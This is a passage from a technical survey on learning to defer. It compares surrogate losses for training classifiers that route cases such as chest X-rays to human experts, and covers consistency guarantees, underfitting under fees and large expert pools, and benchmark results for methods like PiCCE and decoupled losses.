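The exact program falls short of the optimum because it has too little data. L_RS falls short by a further 6.6 points. It is a different quantity from the error rate, training with it can stop at a local minimum, and its guarantee does not cover noisy labels.

The advantage shrinks with neural networks. On CIFAR-10, with the same kind of simulated experts that Mozannar and Sontag used, the new loss beat the second-best method by 0.8 points on average and 2.8 at most. In the image tests and the tests with real human answers, Mozannar and colleagues added a cross-entropy term so that deferred cases would also help train the classifier. The mixed loss is no longer realizable-consistent. They chose the mixing weight and a deferral threshold on validation data.

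No method was the most accurate on all the human data. On the most distorted photographs in ImageNet-16H, the new loss gave 75.5% accuracy and the cross-entropy surrogate 70.7%, but deferring whenever the classifier's confidence was low gave 75.6%. On two of the four chest X-ray tasks, no method made the human and classifier together more accurate than the human reader alone, and the new method deferred those X-rays to the reader.

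### Is the new loss also Bayes-consistent?

Mozannar and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that L_RS is Bayes-consistent. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* answers yes for free experts, and places the loss in a wider family. The derivation starts by rewriting the deferral loss for one expert with cost c:

L_def = c·1{d ≠ y} + (1 − c)·1{d ≠ y and d ≠ K + 1}

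A right answer gives 0, a wrong class gives c + (1 − c) = 1, and deferring gives c. Replacing the two indicators with a decreasing function Ψ of the matching probabilities gives

L_Ψ = c·Ψ(p_y) + (1 − c)·Ψ(p_y + p_{K+1})

With Ψ(t) = −log t and a free expert, this is half of L_RS. Ψ(t) can also be (1 − t^q)/q for q between 0 and 1, which gives generalised cross-entropy, or 1 − t. All three resulting losses are realizable-consistent for hypothesis sets closed under scaling, by the three-step argument above.

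For the logarithmic version, the paper states that the excess deferral risk is at most √(2t), where t is the excess surrogate risk. A small case contradicts this. Take a film with posteriors of 0.6 for normal and 0.4 for pneumonia, and a free expert who calls every such film normal. Up to the factor of 2, the average loss is

−0.6 log(p_1 + p_3) − 0.4 log p_2

where p_3 is the probability of deferring. It is lowest when p_2 = 0.4 and p_1 + p_3 = 0.6, whatever the split between p_1 and p_3. If training ends at 0.3 each, the system answers "pneumonia" and is wrong 60% of the time, although both "normal" and deferring would be wrong only 40% of the time. The excess surrogate risk is 0 and the excess deferral risk is 0.2. Generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7 has the same defect when the two posteriors are closer, for example 0.52 and 0.48.

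In that case, training might still settle on a good split. That chance can disappear if the expert knows more than x. For example, with the same posteriors and an expert who is right 70% of the time whatever the diagnosis, the system should defer. But the logarithmic loss has a single minimum, at 0.391 for normal, 0.222 for pneumonia and 0.386 for deferring, so the system answers "normal". The paper limits its claim for the logarithmic loss to costs that equal the error of an expert whose answer is a fixed function of x.

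The linear choice, Ψ(t) = 1 − t, has neither problem. L_Ψ equals the total probability of the wrong classes plus c·p_{K+1}, which is the softmax-smoothed deferral loss. The most probable option has probability at least 1/(K + 1), so for any cost between 0 and 1, the regret of choosing it is at most K + 1 times the excess surrogate loss. The linear version is therefore both Bayes-consistent and realizable-consistent, but Montreuil and colleagues point out that its training signal is weak when the model puts little probability on any right option.

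These losses performed about equally well in the paper's experiments. On human labels for CIFAR-10 images, system accuracy ranged from 96.3% for the cross-entropy surrogate to 96.8% for the version with q = 0.7, with standard deviations of up to 0.55 points over three runs. Results on hate speech and on predictions of reoffending were just as close.

### Why a bound for H does not settle the realizable case

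An H-consistency bound holds for every distribution, including realizable ones. In ordinary classification, if a perfect model exists in a set closed under scaling, multiplying its scores by a large constant drives the cross-entropy towards 0 on every film at once. The minimizability gap is then 0, so by the bound any model that minimises the surrogate has zero error.

In deferral the gap can remain. In the example with four groups of films, if we could choose the best model separately for each film, the cross-entropy surrogate could fall to 2 log 2 on group A and to 0 on the other three, an average of 0.52. The best single model in the family only reaches 0.69, because its "normal" score cannot be high on both A and C, so the gap is 0.17. With one expert, the bound for this surrogate has the form √(4t), and a gap of 0.17 in place of t would allow an excess deferral risk of 0.83, although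 the family contains a perfect model.

Realizable consistency does not imply Bayes consistency either. It covers only distributions on which some model makes no errors, and it gives no rate at which the error falls as the surrogate loss approaches its minimum. The mixture loss is realizable-consistent, but minimising it still sends films to the wrong reader when labels are noisy.

Mao and colleagues studied cases between perfect data and arbitrary data. A film's margin is the difference in expected cost between the best option and the second best. They assume that small margins are rare: the probability of a margin of at most u is at most B·u^{α/(1−α)}, for some constant B and some α between 0 and 1. If H also contains a model as good as the Bayes-optimal rule, a square-root bound, of order √t, improves to one of order t^{1/(2−α)}. Ignoring constants, t = 0.0001 gives a bound of 0.01 when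 α is 0, about 0.002 when α is 0.5, and close to 0.0001 as α approaches 1. But t still includes the surrogate's minimizability gap, so this improvement does not fix the cross-entropy surrogate in the four-group example.

### Several experts

In the same 2025 work, Mao and colleagues extended the family to J experts. For free experts, let R be the number who read the film correctly. Their surrogate is

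(1 − R)·Ψ(p_y) + Σ_j 1{m_j = y}·Ψ(p_y + p_{K+j})

With one expert, the weight 1 − R is never negative. With two right experts it is −1, and the loss becomes log p_y − log(p_y + p_{K+1}) − log(p_y + p_{K+2}), which falls without limit as p_y approaches 0. At p_y = 0.001, with the rest of the probability split evenly between the two experts, the loss is −5.5. A model could therefore use very negative losses on films that both experts read correctly to offset errors on other films.

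Mao and colleagues' theorem on realizable consistency therefore requires Ψ to approach 1 at 0 and 0 at 1, which excludes the logarithm. They count generalised cross-entropy as meeting this condition, since a constant factor brings its value at 0 to 1. But a bounded loss can still have the problem. With q = 0.7 and two experts who are both right, an even split between them gives a loss of −0.33, while confidently deferring to one of them gives 0. In a restricted family, a model that splits between the experts on these films and gets a few others wrong can therefore have a lower loss than a perfect one.

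The linear version is again safe because it is still the smoothed deferral loss. Mao and colleagues prove an H-consistency bound for it with a factor of K + J.

Mao and colleagues tested two versions, q = 0.7 and the linear one, on realizable synthetic data with two experts. Both came close to 100% accuracy, but the cross-entropy surrogates for several experts did not. Each expert was right only on the inputs assigned to it, so the two were never right on the same input and the weakness of the q = 0.7 version could not appear. Mao and colleagues list overlapping expertise among the cases that need more testing.

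On four image datasets, with two experts who each knew a separate 30% of the classes, the linear version was about as accurate as the older losses. On the house-number photographs it was right 96.1% of the time, compared with 95.9% for the loss of Verma and colleagues, but it classified only 27% of the images itself, compared with 65%. Deferral carried no penalty in these tests, even for images that the classifier could have read.

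## Why does the classifier get worse when experts charge fees or grow in number?

Bayes consistency and realizable consistency both describe a loss at its minimum. Real training has limited data and usually stops short of the minimum, so the classifier inside a deferral system can fit the labels much worse than the same network trained alone. This underfitting has two known triggers, a fee for consulting the expert and a large pool of experts.

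### How a fee flattens the class targets

Take one expert with accuracy a and fee β. The general loss by Mozannar and Sontag weights each option by the highest cost on that example minus the option's own cost. If the expert is right, the true class has weight 1, deferring has weight 1 − β and the wrong classes have weight 0. If the expert is wrong, the highest cost is 1 + β, so the true class has weight 1 + β, deferring has weight 0 and every wrong class has weight β. On average, class k has the weight

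η_k + β(1 − a)

and deferring has (1 − β)a. The softmax probabilities at the minimum are these weights divided by their sum, 1 + Kβ(1 − a) + (1 − β)a.

Suppose there are 100 classes, the fee is 0.1 and the expert is right 70% of the time. Each class's weight is its posterior plus 0.03, and the weights, including the one for deferring, add up to 4.63. Dividing by this total gives classes with posteriors of 0.6 and 0.1 probabilities of about 0.136 and 0.028. Deferring also gets about 0.136, because the expert's accuracy minus the fee is 0.6, which equals the larger posterior.

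The order of the options is still correct, so the loss is consistent. But the gap between the two classes has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.11, compared with 0.29 without the fee, and a smaller gap takes more data to detect. Of the total weight of 4.63, 3 is spread evenly over the 100 classes and carries no information about the image. On an image that the expert misreads, the true class has only 10% of the weight, and the 99 wrong classes share the rest.

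Engineers sometimes do a little of this on purpose to stop a network from becoming overconfident, and they call it label smoothing. In *Post-hoc estimators for learning to defer to an expert*, Narasimhan and colleagues showed that a fee amounts to heavy label smoothing and that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/K. With the hospital's three classes, the same fee would add only 0.09 to a total weight of 1.72, so the X-ray program would get only slightly worse.

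Narasimhan and colleagues analysed a simpler version of the loss, which uses 1 + β as the highest cost on every example and therefore smooths all of them. In the example, it would leave 0.060 and 0.017. They trained a small network on CIFAR-100 with a larger network as the expert. As they raised the fee from 0 to 1, the small network's accuracy fell even on its training images, and its predicted probabilities became steadily more uniform.

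The classifier is damaged most when fees are high, which is also when the system depends on it almost entirely, because deferring is rarely worthwhile. Narasimhan and colleagues found that, at high fees, systems trained with the cross-entropy and one-versus-all surrogates did significantly worse than the small network trained in the ordinary way with no option to defer.

### Keeping the fee away from the classifier

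Narasimhan and colleagues proposed two remedies, both of which train the classifier as if the expert were free. Their threshold correction uses the loss

−log p_y + 1{m = y} φ(g_{K+1}) + 1{m ≠ y} φ(−g_{K+1})

where p_y is a softmax probability computed from the class scores alone and φ is the logistic loss. This gives an estimate p_k of each class posterior and an estimate e(x) of the expert's chance of error. The fee enters only when the system decides, and the system defers if 1 − max_k p_k is at least e(x) + β. In the example, answering costs 0.4 and deferring costs 0.3 + β, so the system defers at a fee of 0.05 and answers at 0.15. The hospital can change the fee without retraining anything.

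The excess risk of this system is at most (1 + β) times the average total error in the class probabilities, plus twice the average error in e(x). If these errors are 0.10 and 0.05 and the fee β is 0.1, the bound is 0.21.

The other remedy freezes the classifier h and trains a separate rejector score r with the loss

1{h(x) ≠ y} φ(r) + c_1(x, y) φ(−r)

At the minimum, r is positive when the classifier's chance of error exceeds the expert's expected cost, including the fee. The next section covers training a classifier first and the deferral rule afterwards.

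On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the experts were networks trained on only some of the classes. Both remedies beat the cross-entropy and one-versus-all surrogates at most fee levels, and the advantage was largest when the system deferred few images. Threshold correction was slightly better than the trained rejector. On a synthetic task with linear classifiers, the trained rejector was better, because a linear model could not estimate the class probabilities well enough for threshold correction to work. Narasimhan and colleagues warn that any weakness in the first classifier carries over to the final system.

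Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, kept a single round of training and changed the loss instead. Their starting point is that the extra weight β(1 − a) is there to make the comparison with the expert come out right, and only the likeliest class takes part in that comparison. Nobody knows the likeliest class in advance, so they use the class that currently has the highest score:

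−log p_y − β·1{m ≠ y}·log(max_k p_k) − (1 − β)·1{m = y}·log p_{K+1}

with the maximum over the K classes. In the example the weights now add up to 1.66, and the probabilities are 0.38 for the top class, 0.06 for the other class and 0.38 for deferring. The gap is 0.32, and it no longer depends on the number of classes.

Liu and colleagues proved that using the model's own guess does not lock in early mistakes at the minimum of the loss. Giving the extra weight to any class but the likeliest leads to a higher minimum loss, so the loss is still consistent. The proof covers versions built on cross-entropy, one-versus-all and the asymmetric softmax. However, the loss is no longer convex, because the maximum puts a downward kink in it wherever two classes tie for the highest value.

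They tested the three versions on CIFAR-100 with a simulated expert who was right 94% of the time on half of the classes and guessed on the others. The table shows the average deferral loss, fees included, multiplied by 100:

| Fee | Cross-entropy | Corrected | One-versus-all | Corrected | Asymmetric softmax | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.2 | 20.6 | 24.7 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 21.7 |
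| 0.2 | 25.4 | 22.4 | 31.5 | 23.6 | 26.3 | 22.6 |
| 0.3 | 31.7 | 23.8 | 42.7 | 24.0 | 30.7 | 23.2 |
| 0.4 | 35.3 | 24.4 | 50.7 | 25.2 | 35.1 | 23.4 |

The uncorrected losses got much worse as the fee rose, while the corrected ones rose by a few points. The differences were smaller on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, as expected from the 1/K argument. At a fee of 0.4, one-versus-all had a loss of 13.7 and its corrected version had 12.3.

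Liu and colleagues left the post-hoc remedies out of these tests on the grounds that they require retraining. The trained rejector does, but threshold correction does not, so the tests do not show whether changing the loss works better than changing the threshold.

### Many free experts

Liu and colleagues showed in 2026 that the classifier can underfit when there are several experts, even with no fee and therefore no smoothing term. As derived earlier, the cross-entropy surrogate divides every class posterior by 1 + Σ_j a_j. With ten experts who are each right 80% of the time, the divisor is 9, so posteriors of 0.6 and 0.3 become about 0.067 and 0.033, and the experts' labels hold 89% of the weight.

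They tested this on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds. In the basic design, each simulated expert was right on 85% of images of its own five breeds and 75% of other dogs, and guessed on everything else. More experts therefore meant more expertise, and the best possible system could only improve. The errors of the trained systems, in per cent, were:

| Number of experts | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, one expert per example | One-versus-all | One-versus-all, one expert per example |
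|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42.7 | 42.1 | 45.8 | 42.4 |
| 12 | 46.4 | 41.5 | 57.7 | 42.5 |
| 20 | 48.0 | 41.3 | 66.6 | 42.3 |

Under the ordinary losses, the classifier's accuracy fell as experts were added, and most ImageNet images have to go to the classifier because the experts know only dogs. The columns marked "one expert per example" show results for the remedy described below.

Liu and colleagues attribute both failures to the flattened targets, which fits cross-entropy but cannot explain one-versus-all, which failed far more badly. In the one-versus-all loss, each class has its own detector, whose target is η_k however many experts there are. A likelier cause is the network that all the detectors share. Each new expert adds a full-weight term to the loss, so with 20 experts the shared features may come to suit the experts' detectors more than the class detectors.

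### Crediting one expert per example

Liu and colleagues rejected the simple repair of keeping only the term for the expert with the highest score, because it would make the loss discontinuous. If the highest-scoring expert is wrong on an example, the expert term is 0, but it becomes positive as soon as a correct expert's score is higher.

Their method, PiCCE (Pick the Confident and Correct Expert), considers only the experts who were right on the example and keeps the loss term for the one with the highest score. When two such experts tie, their terms are equal, so the loss is continuous. The divisor becomes 1 plus the probability that at least one expert is right, so it never exceeds 2. For the ten experts above, the posteriors of 0.6 and 0.3 shrink to no less than 0.30 and 0.15.

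Liu and colleagues proved that PiCCE is consistent under a condition on how the experts' answers overlap. One expert must be the most accurate, and adding that expert to any group of the others must give a larger increase in the chance that at least one member is right than adding a different expert would. The condition holds, for instance, if the experts' answers are independent given the true class and the best expert is at least as good as the others on every class and strictly better on one. With two experts, the condition requires only that one be more accurate than the other.

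With three experts, Liu and colleagues' condition can fail, and the loss can then lead the system to defer to the wrong expert. Suppose that, out of 100 images that look alike, A and B are both right on 50, A and C on 20, B alone on 15 and C alone on 15. A is right on 70, B on 65 and C on 35, so the system should defer to A. But B and C together cover all 100 images, and the loss is lowest when B gets the credit for 65, C for 35 and A for none. The expert part of the loss is then 1.34, compared with 1.51 if A gets the credit wherever A is right, so the trained system would defer to B. Liu and colleagues describe their condition as sufficient but not necessary, and some cases violate it without harm.

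PiCCE also estimates accuracy only for the best expert. Every other expert's score reflects how often that expert is right when all higher-scoring experts are wrong. PiCCE therefore does not provide each expert's individual accuracy, which is needed to apply fees or limits set after training.

PiCCE also did better than cross-entropy as real annotators were added. On MiceBone, an image dataset with several human labels per image, raising the number of annotators from two to eight increased the cross-entropy system's error from 15.2% to 16.7% but reduced PiCCE's from 15.2% to 13.4%. On the Chaoyang histopathology images, both got worse, from 1.3% to 3.4% for cross-entropy and from 1.2% to 2.0% for PiCCE.

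### What five losses do to a single example

Montreuil and colleagues replied later in 2026 that PiCCE replaces one problem with another. For five losses that score classes and experts together, they examined the slope of the loss with respect to each score on a single training example. Gradient descent raises a score whose slope is negative and lowers one whose slope is positive.

For the cross-entropy surrogate, let R be the number of experts who are right on the example. The slope for option i is

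(1 + R) p_i − 1{option i is right}

so the example pulls on the scores with a total weight of 1 + R. With 20 experts, an image that all of them read correctly has 21 times the weight of an image that none of them does. Training therefore concentrates on the images that someone else could handle, at the expense of those where the system has only its classifier. Copying an expert has the same effect as adding one. With posteriors of 0.6 and 0.4 and one expert who is right 90% of the time, the class probabilities at the minimum are 0.316 and 0.211. With four copies of that expert they are 0.130 and 0.087, although the best decision is the same. Montreuil and colleagues prove that generalised cross-entropy and its relatives also multiply the slopes in this way.

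PiCCE limits the weight to 2. But the slope of the loss with respect to the score of a correct expert who was not picked is 2p, which is positive, so training lowers that expert's score as if the expert had been wrong. For example, if a generalist has probability 0.30, a specialist has probability 0.20, and both are right, the generalist is picked. The slopes are −0.40 for the generalist and +0.40 for the specialist, so the gap between them widens.

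The consistency theorem describes the lowest point of the loss, but gradient descent can stop elsewhere, so this does not contradict the theorem. In the earlier group of inputs, the specialist is right on 75%, the generalist on 60%, and both on 55%. If the generalist starts with the higher probability, it gets credit for its whole 60%, and the specialist is left with the 20% that it alone gets right. The probabilities settle at 0.33 for the generalist and 0.11 for the specialist. All the slopes are zero there, so training stops, even though the loss has a lower minimum at 0.42 for the specialist and 0.03 for the generalist. In a synthetic test with a rare specialist, PiCCE chose the specialist with probability 0 on the inputs that both experts read correctly.

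The linear loss for several experts in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) has the weak training signal noted earlier. If S is the total probability of the right options, the training signal on them adds up to S(1 − S), which is at most 1/4. On any one example, the loss also has no term that favours a better expert over a worse one if both were right.

The asymmetric softmax of Cao and colleagues lets errors about the experts leak into the class scores, as noted earlier. Montreuil and colleagues give an example with three classes and four experts, where class 2 is the true one. Without the leak, the slopes of the loss with respect to the three class scores are 0.50, −0.75 and 0.25. With it, they are 0.50, −1.15 and −0.15, so training also raises the score of the wrong class 3. The leak can grow with the number of experts.

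One-versus-all has none of these defects because each score has its own term. Its weakness, described earlier, is that the class estimates need not add up to 1.

### The decoupled loss

The loss that Montreuil and colleagues propose, introduced earlier, has a softmax for the classes and a separate sigmoid for each expert, whose estimated accuracy is u_j. Its slopes are

class k: p_k − 1{k = y}

expert j: (λ/J)(u_j − 1{m_j = y})

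The slopes for the class scores do not depend on the experts' answers, and training raises every correct expert's score, regardless of who else was right. With one expert and λ = 1, this loss is exactly the hybrid loss that Narasimhan and colleagues used for threshold correction in 2022. Extending it to many experts adds the division by J, which keeps the total weight of the expert terms at λ as the pool grows.

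The proof of the excess-risk bound is short. At a given x, the excess surrogate loss is a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far an estimated distribution is from the true one. There is one for the class probabilities and one for each expert's accuracy, multiplied by λ/J. Pinsker's inequality turns each divergence into a limit on the error of the estimates. Choosing the best-looking option costs at most twice the largest error, as shown earlier for estimated costs, and this gives

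excess deferral risk ≤ max{√2, √(2J/λ)} · √t

where t is the excess surrogate risk.

If λ is at least J, the constant is √2 for any number of experts, and t = 0.01 limits the excess risk to 0.14. If λ stays at 1, the bound for ten experts is 0.45, hardly better than the 0.47 for the cross-entropy surrogate. But raising λ with J makes the experts' terms dominate any features that the two parts share, which is the problem that dividing by J was meant to avoid. Montreuil and colleagues note that the bound gives no way to choose λ. They also show that the constant for one-versus-all is √2, yet that loss did very badly with many experts on ImageNet. The bound therefore does not account for the decoupled loss's results, and the slopes are the better explanation.

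The rule for fees described earlier changes only the experts' targets and the final comparison. In the example with 100 classes, the fee therefore does not smooth the class probabilities, which stay at 0.6 and 0.1. When the experts are free, u_j estimates plain accuracy, so a hospital could also train without fees and subtract them at decision time.

### Benchmarks for the decoupled loss

Montreuil and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 8, 16 or 32 simulated experts whose correct answers overlapped heavily, so that extra experts added little. The figures are percentages averaged over four runs, and the last two columns show how accurate the system's classifier would be if it answered every image:

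| Method | System, 8 experts | System, 16 | System, 32 | Its classifier, 8 | Its classifier, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 91.8 | 91.9 | 91.9 | 90.9 | 90.8 |
| Classifier trained alone | 91.0 | 91.1 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| One-versus-all | 90.1 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 87.5 | 84.4 |
| PiCCE | 85.8 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0 | 82.7 | 78.3 | 83.1 | 68.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 81.5 | 79.0 | 71.2 | 90.2 | 87.2 |
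| Linear loss | 70.3 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

Only the system trained with the decoupled loss beat the classifier trained alone, by about one point. The experts were so redundant that deferring could improve accuracy only slightly but could reduce it a lot. With 32 experts, the cross-entropy system's classifier was still 87.2% accurate, but the system as a whole was only 71.2% accurate. Most of its drop in accuracy therefore came from sending images to experts who were less accurate on them than its own classifier. Underfitting better explains the asymmetric softmax's decline, since its classifier's accuracy fell to 68.0%. With the linear loss, the classifier performed at chance.

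Montreuil and colleagues tested whether shared features cause the harm, using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and eight specialists that they copied to make pools of 16 and 32. The decoupled loss beat cross-entropy in all 36 matched comparisons. It was still 2.2 to 2.5 points ahead when the classes and the experts had separate networks, so the shared softmax harms cross-entropy even without shared features.

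On Covertype, a table of forest measurements, the experts were five pre-trained models. The decoupled system was right 93.4% of the time, against 92.9% for a classifier trained alone. Its classifier would have reached 94.1% without deferring, so training with the experts improved the classifier, but deferring lost some of that gain. Choosing perfectly among the five models would have beaten the best of them by 9.8 points, so the system left most of the available expertise unused.

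The gaps between methods are much smaller with human annotators. CIFAR-10H contains many people's labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. Montreuil and colleagues drew 5, 10 or 20 answers per image and trained only the final linear layer on top of a frozen network. In the main comparison, the decoupled system was 96.2% accurate for every pool size. The linear loss reached about 94.7%, and the other methods ranged from 95.3% to 96.0%. Standard deviations over three runs were 0.1 to 0.5 points. A classifier without deferral reached 89%, so asking people improved accuracy far more than the choice of loss did.

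Two aspects of that test probably narrowed the gaps. The network was frozen, so the experts' terms could not change its features, and the classifiers of every method except the linear one stayed between 88.6% and 89.2%. Each "expert" was also a position in a list, filled by different people for different images, so there were no individual strengths to learn.

Separate teams have confirmed the underfitting. In 2024, Liu and colleagues reproduced the effect of fees that Narasimhan and colleagues had reported, and Montreuil and colleagues, testing competing methods, found that cross-entropy systems get worse as experts are added. But the comparisons that favour each remedy come from the team that proposed it. PiCCE did well in its developers' tests but did worse than a plain classifier when Montreuil and colleagues tested it on different data with more redundant experts. The two teams also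 got different results for one-versus-all, which did much worse than cross-entropy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and much better on CIFAR-10's ten.

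## Can the classifier be trained first and the deferral rule added afterwards?

Most of the losses described so far train the classifier and the deferral rule together, and many of their problems arise because the two interfere with each other. The alternative is to train the classifier as if no expert existed, and then work out when to defer.

### Estimating first and deciding later

The plug-in approach takes the Bayes-optimal rule and puts estimates in place of the unknown probabilities:

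1. Train a classifier with cross-entropy and use its class probabilities as estimates of η_k(x).
2. For each expert, train another model to predict whether that expert will be right, which gives an estimate of a_j(x).
3. Compare the largest class probability with the largest estimated accuracy minus fee, and choose the option with the larger number.

The hospital can train the classifier on every film with a known diagnosis, and the expert models on the few thousand films that the radiologist and the specialist have also read. A new fee changes only the final comparison, and a new specialist requires only one new model.

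As shown earlier, if every estimate is within ε of the truth, the excess cost at x is at most 2ε, because the chosen option can look up to ε better than it is and the best option up to ε worse. The excess can equal 2ε. For example, if answering is worth 0.70 and deferring 0.80, an error of 0.05 in each estimate can make both 0.75, and breaking the tie in favour of answering then gives an excess cost of 0.10.

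Montreuil and colleagues bound two kinds of error separately. If the class estimates are within ε_c of the true values and the expert estimates are within ε_e, a wrong choice between answering and deferring adds at most ε_c + ε_e to the loss, while a wrong choice between two experts adds at most 2ε_e. A better classifier therefore doesn't help the system choose between the radiologist and the specialist.

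The system can choose wrongly only where the best two options differ by 2ε or less. If ε is 0.05 and the best two options are within 0.10 of each other on a tenth of the films, the average excess cost is at most 0.01.

Calibration matters near this boundary because the system compares numbers from different models. A network might report 0.95 on films that it gets right 85% of the time. The system still makes the correct choice if the radiologist is right on 70% of them, or on 97%. If she is right on 90%, the system keeps films that it should defer and loses 0.05 in expected accuracy on each. In an example from Montreuil and colleagues, the form of the estimate changes the decision. Three separate class detectors report 0.77, 0.73 and 0.69, and the best expert has an estimated accuracy of 0.70, so the system answers. A softmax over the same underlying scores gives 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, so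 the system defers.

But even a calibrated model can lead to poor deferral decisions. Suppose the classifier is right on 85% of films of every kind, while the expert is right on all films in one half and 60% in the other. A model that estimates the expert's accuracy at 80% on every film is perfectly calibrated, but a system using it never defers and has an error rate of 15%. Deferring only on the half where the expert is always right would reduce the error rate to 7.5%. The 2ε bound requires accurate estimates at each input, not just on average.

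### What a classifier trained alone can miss

Mozannar and Sontag object that a classifier trained alone does not adapt to the expert's strengths and weaknesses. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. A straight line would separate the classes in the smaller group, but part of the larger group needs a curved boundary and part cannot be separated using x at all. A linear classifier trained on all the cases is likely to separate neither group well. The best linear system uses the classifier for the smaller group and sends the larger group to the expert.

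In an invented example, scanner A produces 60% of the films, and on these a dark film means disease and a bright one means normal. Scanner B produces the other 40%, and the meaning is reversed. Half of the films from each scanner are dark. The expert reads scanner A's films perfectly and guesses on scanner B's. The classifier is linear, with brightness and scanner as its two features, so it cannot learn that brightness has opposite meanings on the two scanners. Trained with cross-entropy on all the films, it learns scanner A's pattern and reports a probability of 0.6 for its answer on every film.

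| System | Scanner A (60%) | Scanner B (40%) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | Classifier, all right | Classifier, all wrong | 40% |
| Plug-in rule | Expert, all right | Classifier, all wrong | 40% |
| Same classifier, best possible router | Either, all right | Expert, half right | 20% |
| Classifier and rejector chosen together | Expert, all right | Classifier, all right | 0% |

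The classifier's probability of 0.6 is calibrated, because the classifier is right on 60% of all films. The plug-in rule compares 0.6 with the expert's accuracy of 0.5 on scanner B's films and leaves those films to the classifier, so the whole system does worse than the expert alone, whose error rate is 20%. A router trained on the classifier's actual mistakes would defer these films. Reaching zero errors requires a different classifier that reads scanner B's films correctly. Because that classifier is linear, it must then be wrong on at least half of scanner A's films.

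This advantage depends on the classifier being too simple. A small network with one hidden layer could learn that the meaning of brightness depends on the scanner. It would then classify every film correctly by itself, and the plug-in rule would make no errors either.

Cortes and colleagues' 2016 argument against rejecting on low confidence also concerns limited models, but it does not require joint training. Suppose inputs lie evenly between 0 and 10. Labels are coin flips below 3, always class 0 from 3 to 6 and always class 1 above 6, and abstaining costs 0.2. The best classifier with a single cut-off puts it at 6 and has an error rate of 15%. If confidence means distance from the cut-off, the system can only reject a band centred on 6, so it would have to reject all the correctly classified inputs between 3 and 9 before it reached any coin flips. Its best policy is never to abstain, at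 an average cost of 0.15. Abstaining only below 3 would reduce the average cost to 0.06, and a rejector trained afterwards can learn to do this without any change to the classifier. An ordinary confidence threshold would also work if the model had accurate posteriors, because both classes would have probability 0.5 below 3.

Mozannar and Sontag tested the effect of model size. With linear models, ten features and 1,000 training examples, joint training beat the plug-in method by 6.4 percentage points on average over 200 random problems, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 9.1. The gain appeared only with a version of their loss that ignores the true label wherever the expert is right. The consistent version did no better than the plug-in method, because it still trained the model on labels that the model could not fit. Joint training is therefore not enough if the loss still trains the classifier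 on examples that the expert gets right.

The gains from joint training were smaller with neural networks. On CIFAR-100, joint training was 1.6 points better on average when the simulated expert could recognise between 30 and 90 of the 100 classes, and about equal otherwise. On tweets, with an expert who was less accurate on African-American English, accuracy was 92.9% with joint training and 92.4% with the plug-in system. In the test with 5,000 human-labelled images, the plug-in system was 95.1% accurate, no better than the simulated annotator alone at 95.2%. It answered 79% of the images itself, compared with 52% for the jointly trained system, so it probably deferred too rarely.

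### Training a router on a frozen classifier

Between these two approaches, engineers can freeze the classifier and train a router on records of who was right. Narasimhan and colleagues did this for one expert, as a remedy for underfitting. In 2023, Mao, Mohri and colleagues, in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, proposed a family of losses for any number of experts. The router has J + 1 options, where option 0 is to keep the answer of the frozen classifier h. The score g_0(x) is fixed at the classifier's highest class score, and training changes only the experts' scores. The loss is

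L = 1{h(x) = y} ℓ(g, 0) + Σ_j (1 − c_j) ℓ(g, j)

where ℓ is an ordinary multi-class loss over the J + 1 options. The K class labels of the augmented label set have become a single label, "the classifier is right". With cross-entropy and free experts, the best router gives each option a probability proportional to its chance of being right. If the classifier is right on a film with probability 0.70 and two experts with probabilities 0.90 and 0.60, the router's probabilities are 0.32, 0.41 and 0.27, and the system defers to the more accurate expert.

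Montreuil and colleagues point out a drawback of fixing g_0. Adding 5 to every class score leaves the classifier's predictions and probabilities unchanged but raises g_0 by 5. The router then has to raise every expert's score by the same amount, and a small router may be unable to do so if the shift varies from input to input.

The guarantee has one term for each stage. Let t₁ be the classifier's excess cross-entropy and t₂ the router's excess loss. Let U be the sum over experts of the largest possible value of 1 − c_j, and V the sum of the smallest. With no minimizability gaps, Mao and colleagues prove that

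excess deferral risk ≤ √(2t₁) + √2 · (1 + U) · √(t₂/V)

The first term counts the classifier's errors on all films, including those the system defers, so the bound can be loose when the classifier is weak and the experts are good. The other term makes the bound infinite for the most common cost, where c_j is 1 whenever a free expert is wrong, because the smallest value of 1 − c_j is then 0 and so V is 0. If the router can represent any function, scaling film by film, as in the proof for the augmented label set, replaces this term with √(2(J + 1)t₂). With two experts and t₂ = 0.01, the new term is 0.24.

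Mao and colleagues also proved that their loss is realizable-consistent when each expert's cost is constant, but noted in 2025 that this guarantee does not extend to costs based on errors. The cross-entropy version has the same weakness as the extra-label loss. When the classifier and an expert are both right on a film, a tie gives the lowest loss, so a restricted router may approach ties on such films while making mistakes on others.

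The 2025 work treats the frozen classifier as one of the experts, so the target is Σ_j c_j(x, y) · 1{r(x) = j}. Mao and colleagues derive new losses for this target. When there are two options, such as one classifier and one radiologist, these losses are realizable-consistent and Bayes-consistent, and they have consistency bounds. The guarantees need further assumptions when there are more options.

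With two options, the cost of a decision is c_2 + (c_1 − c_2) · 1{r(x) = 1}, so films on which the two costs are equal don't affect the choice of router. Each remaining film has one correct decision, weighted by the difference in cost, which makes this an ordinary two-class problem. If some linear router makes no avoidable mistake, linear programming finds one in polynomial time. Freezing the classifier therefore removes the choice that made the joint problem NP-hard, although the problem is still hard when the data are noisy. With three options, that choice returns, because the router can pick either of two options that both get a film right. The drawback of freezing the classifier is that it may rule out a perfect system, as it does in the scanner example.

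### Routing among pretrained models

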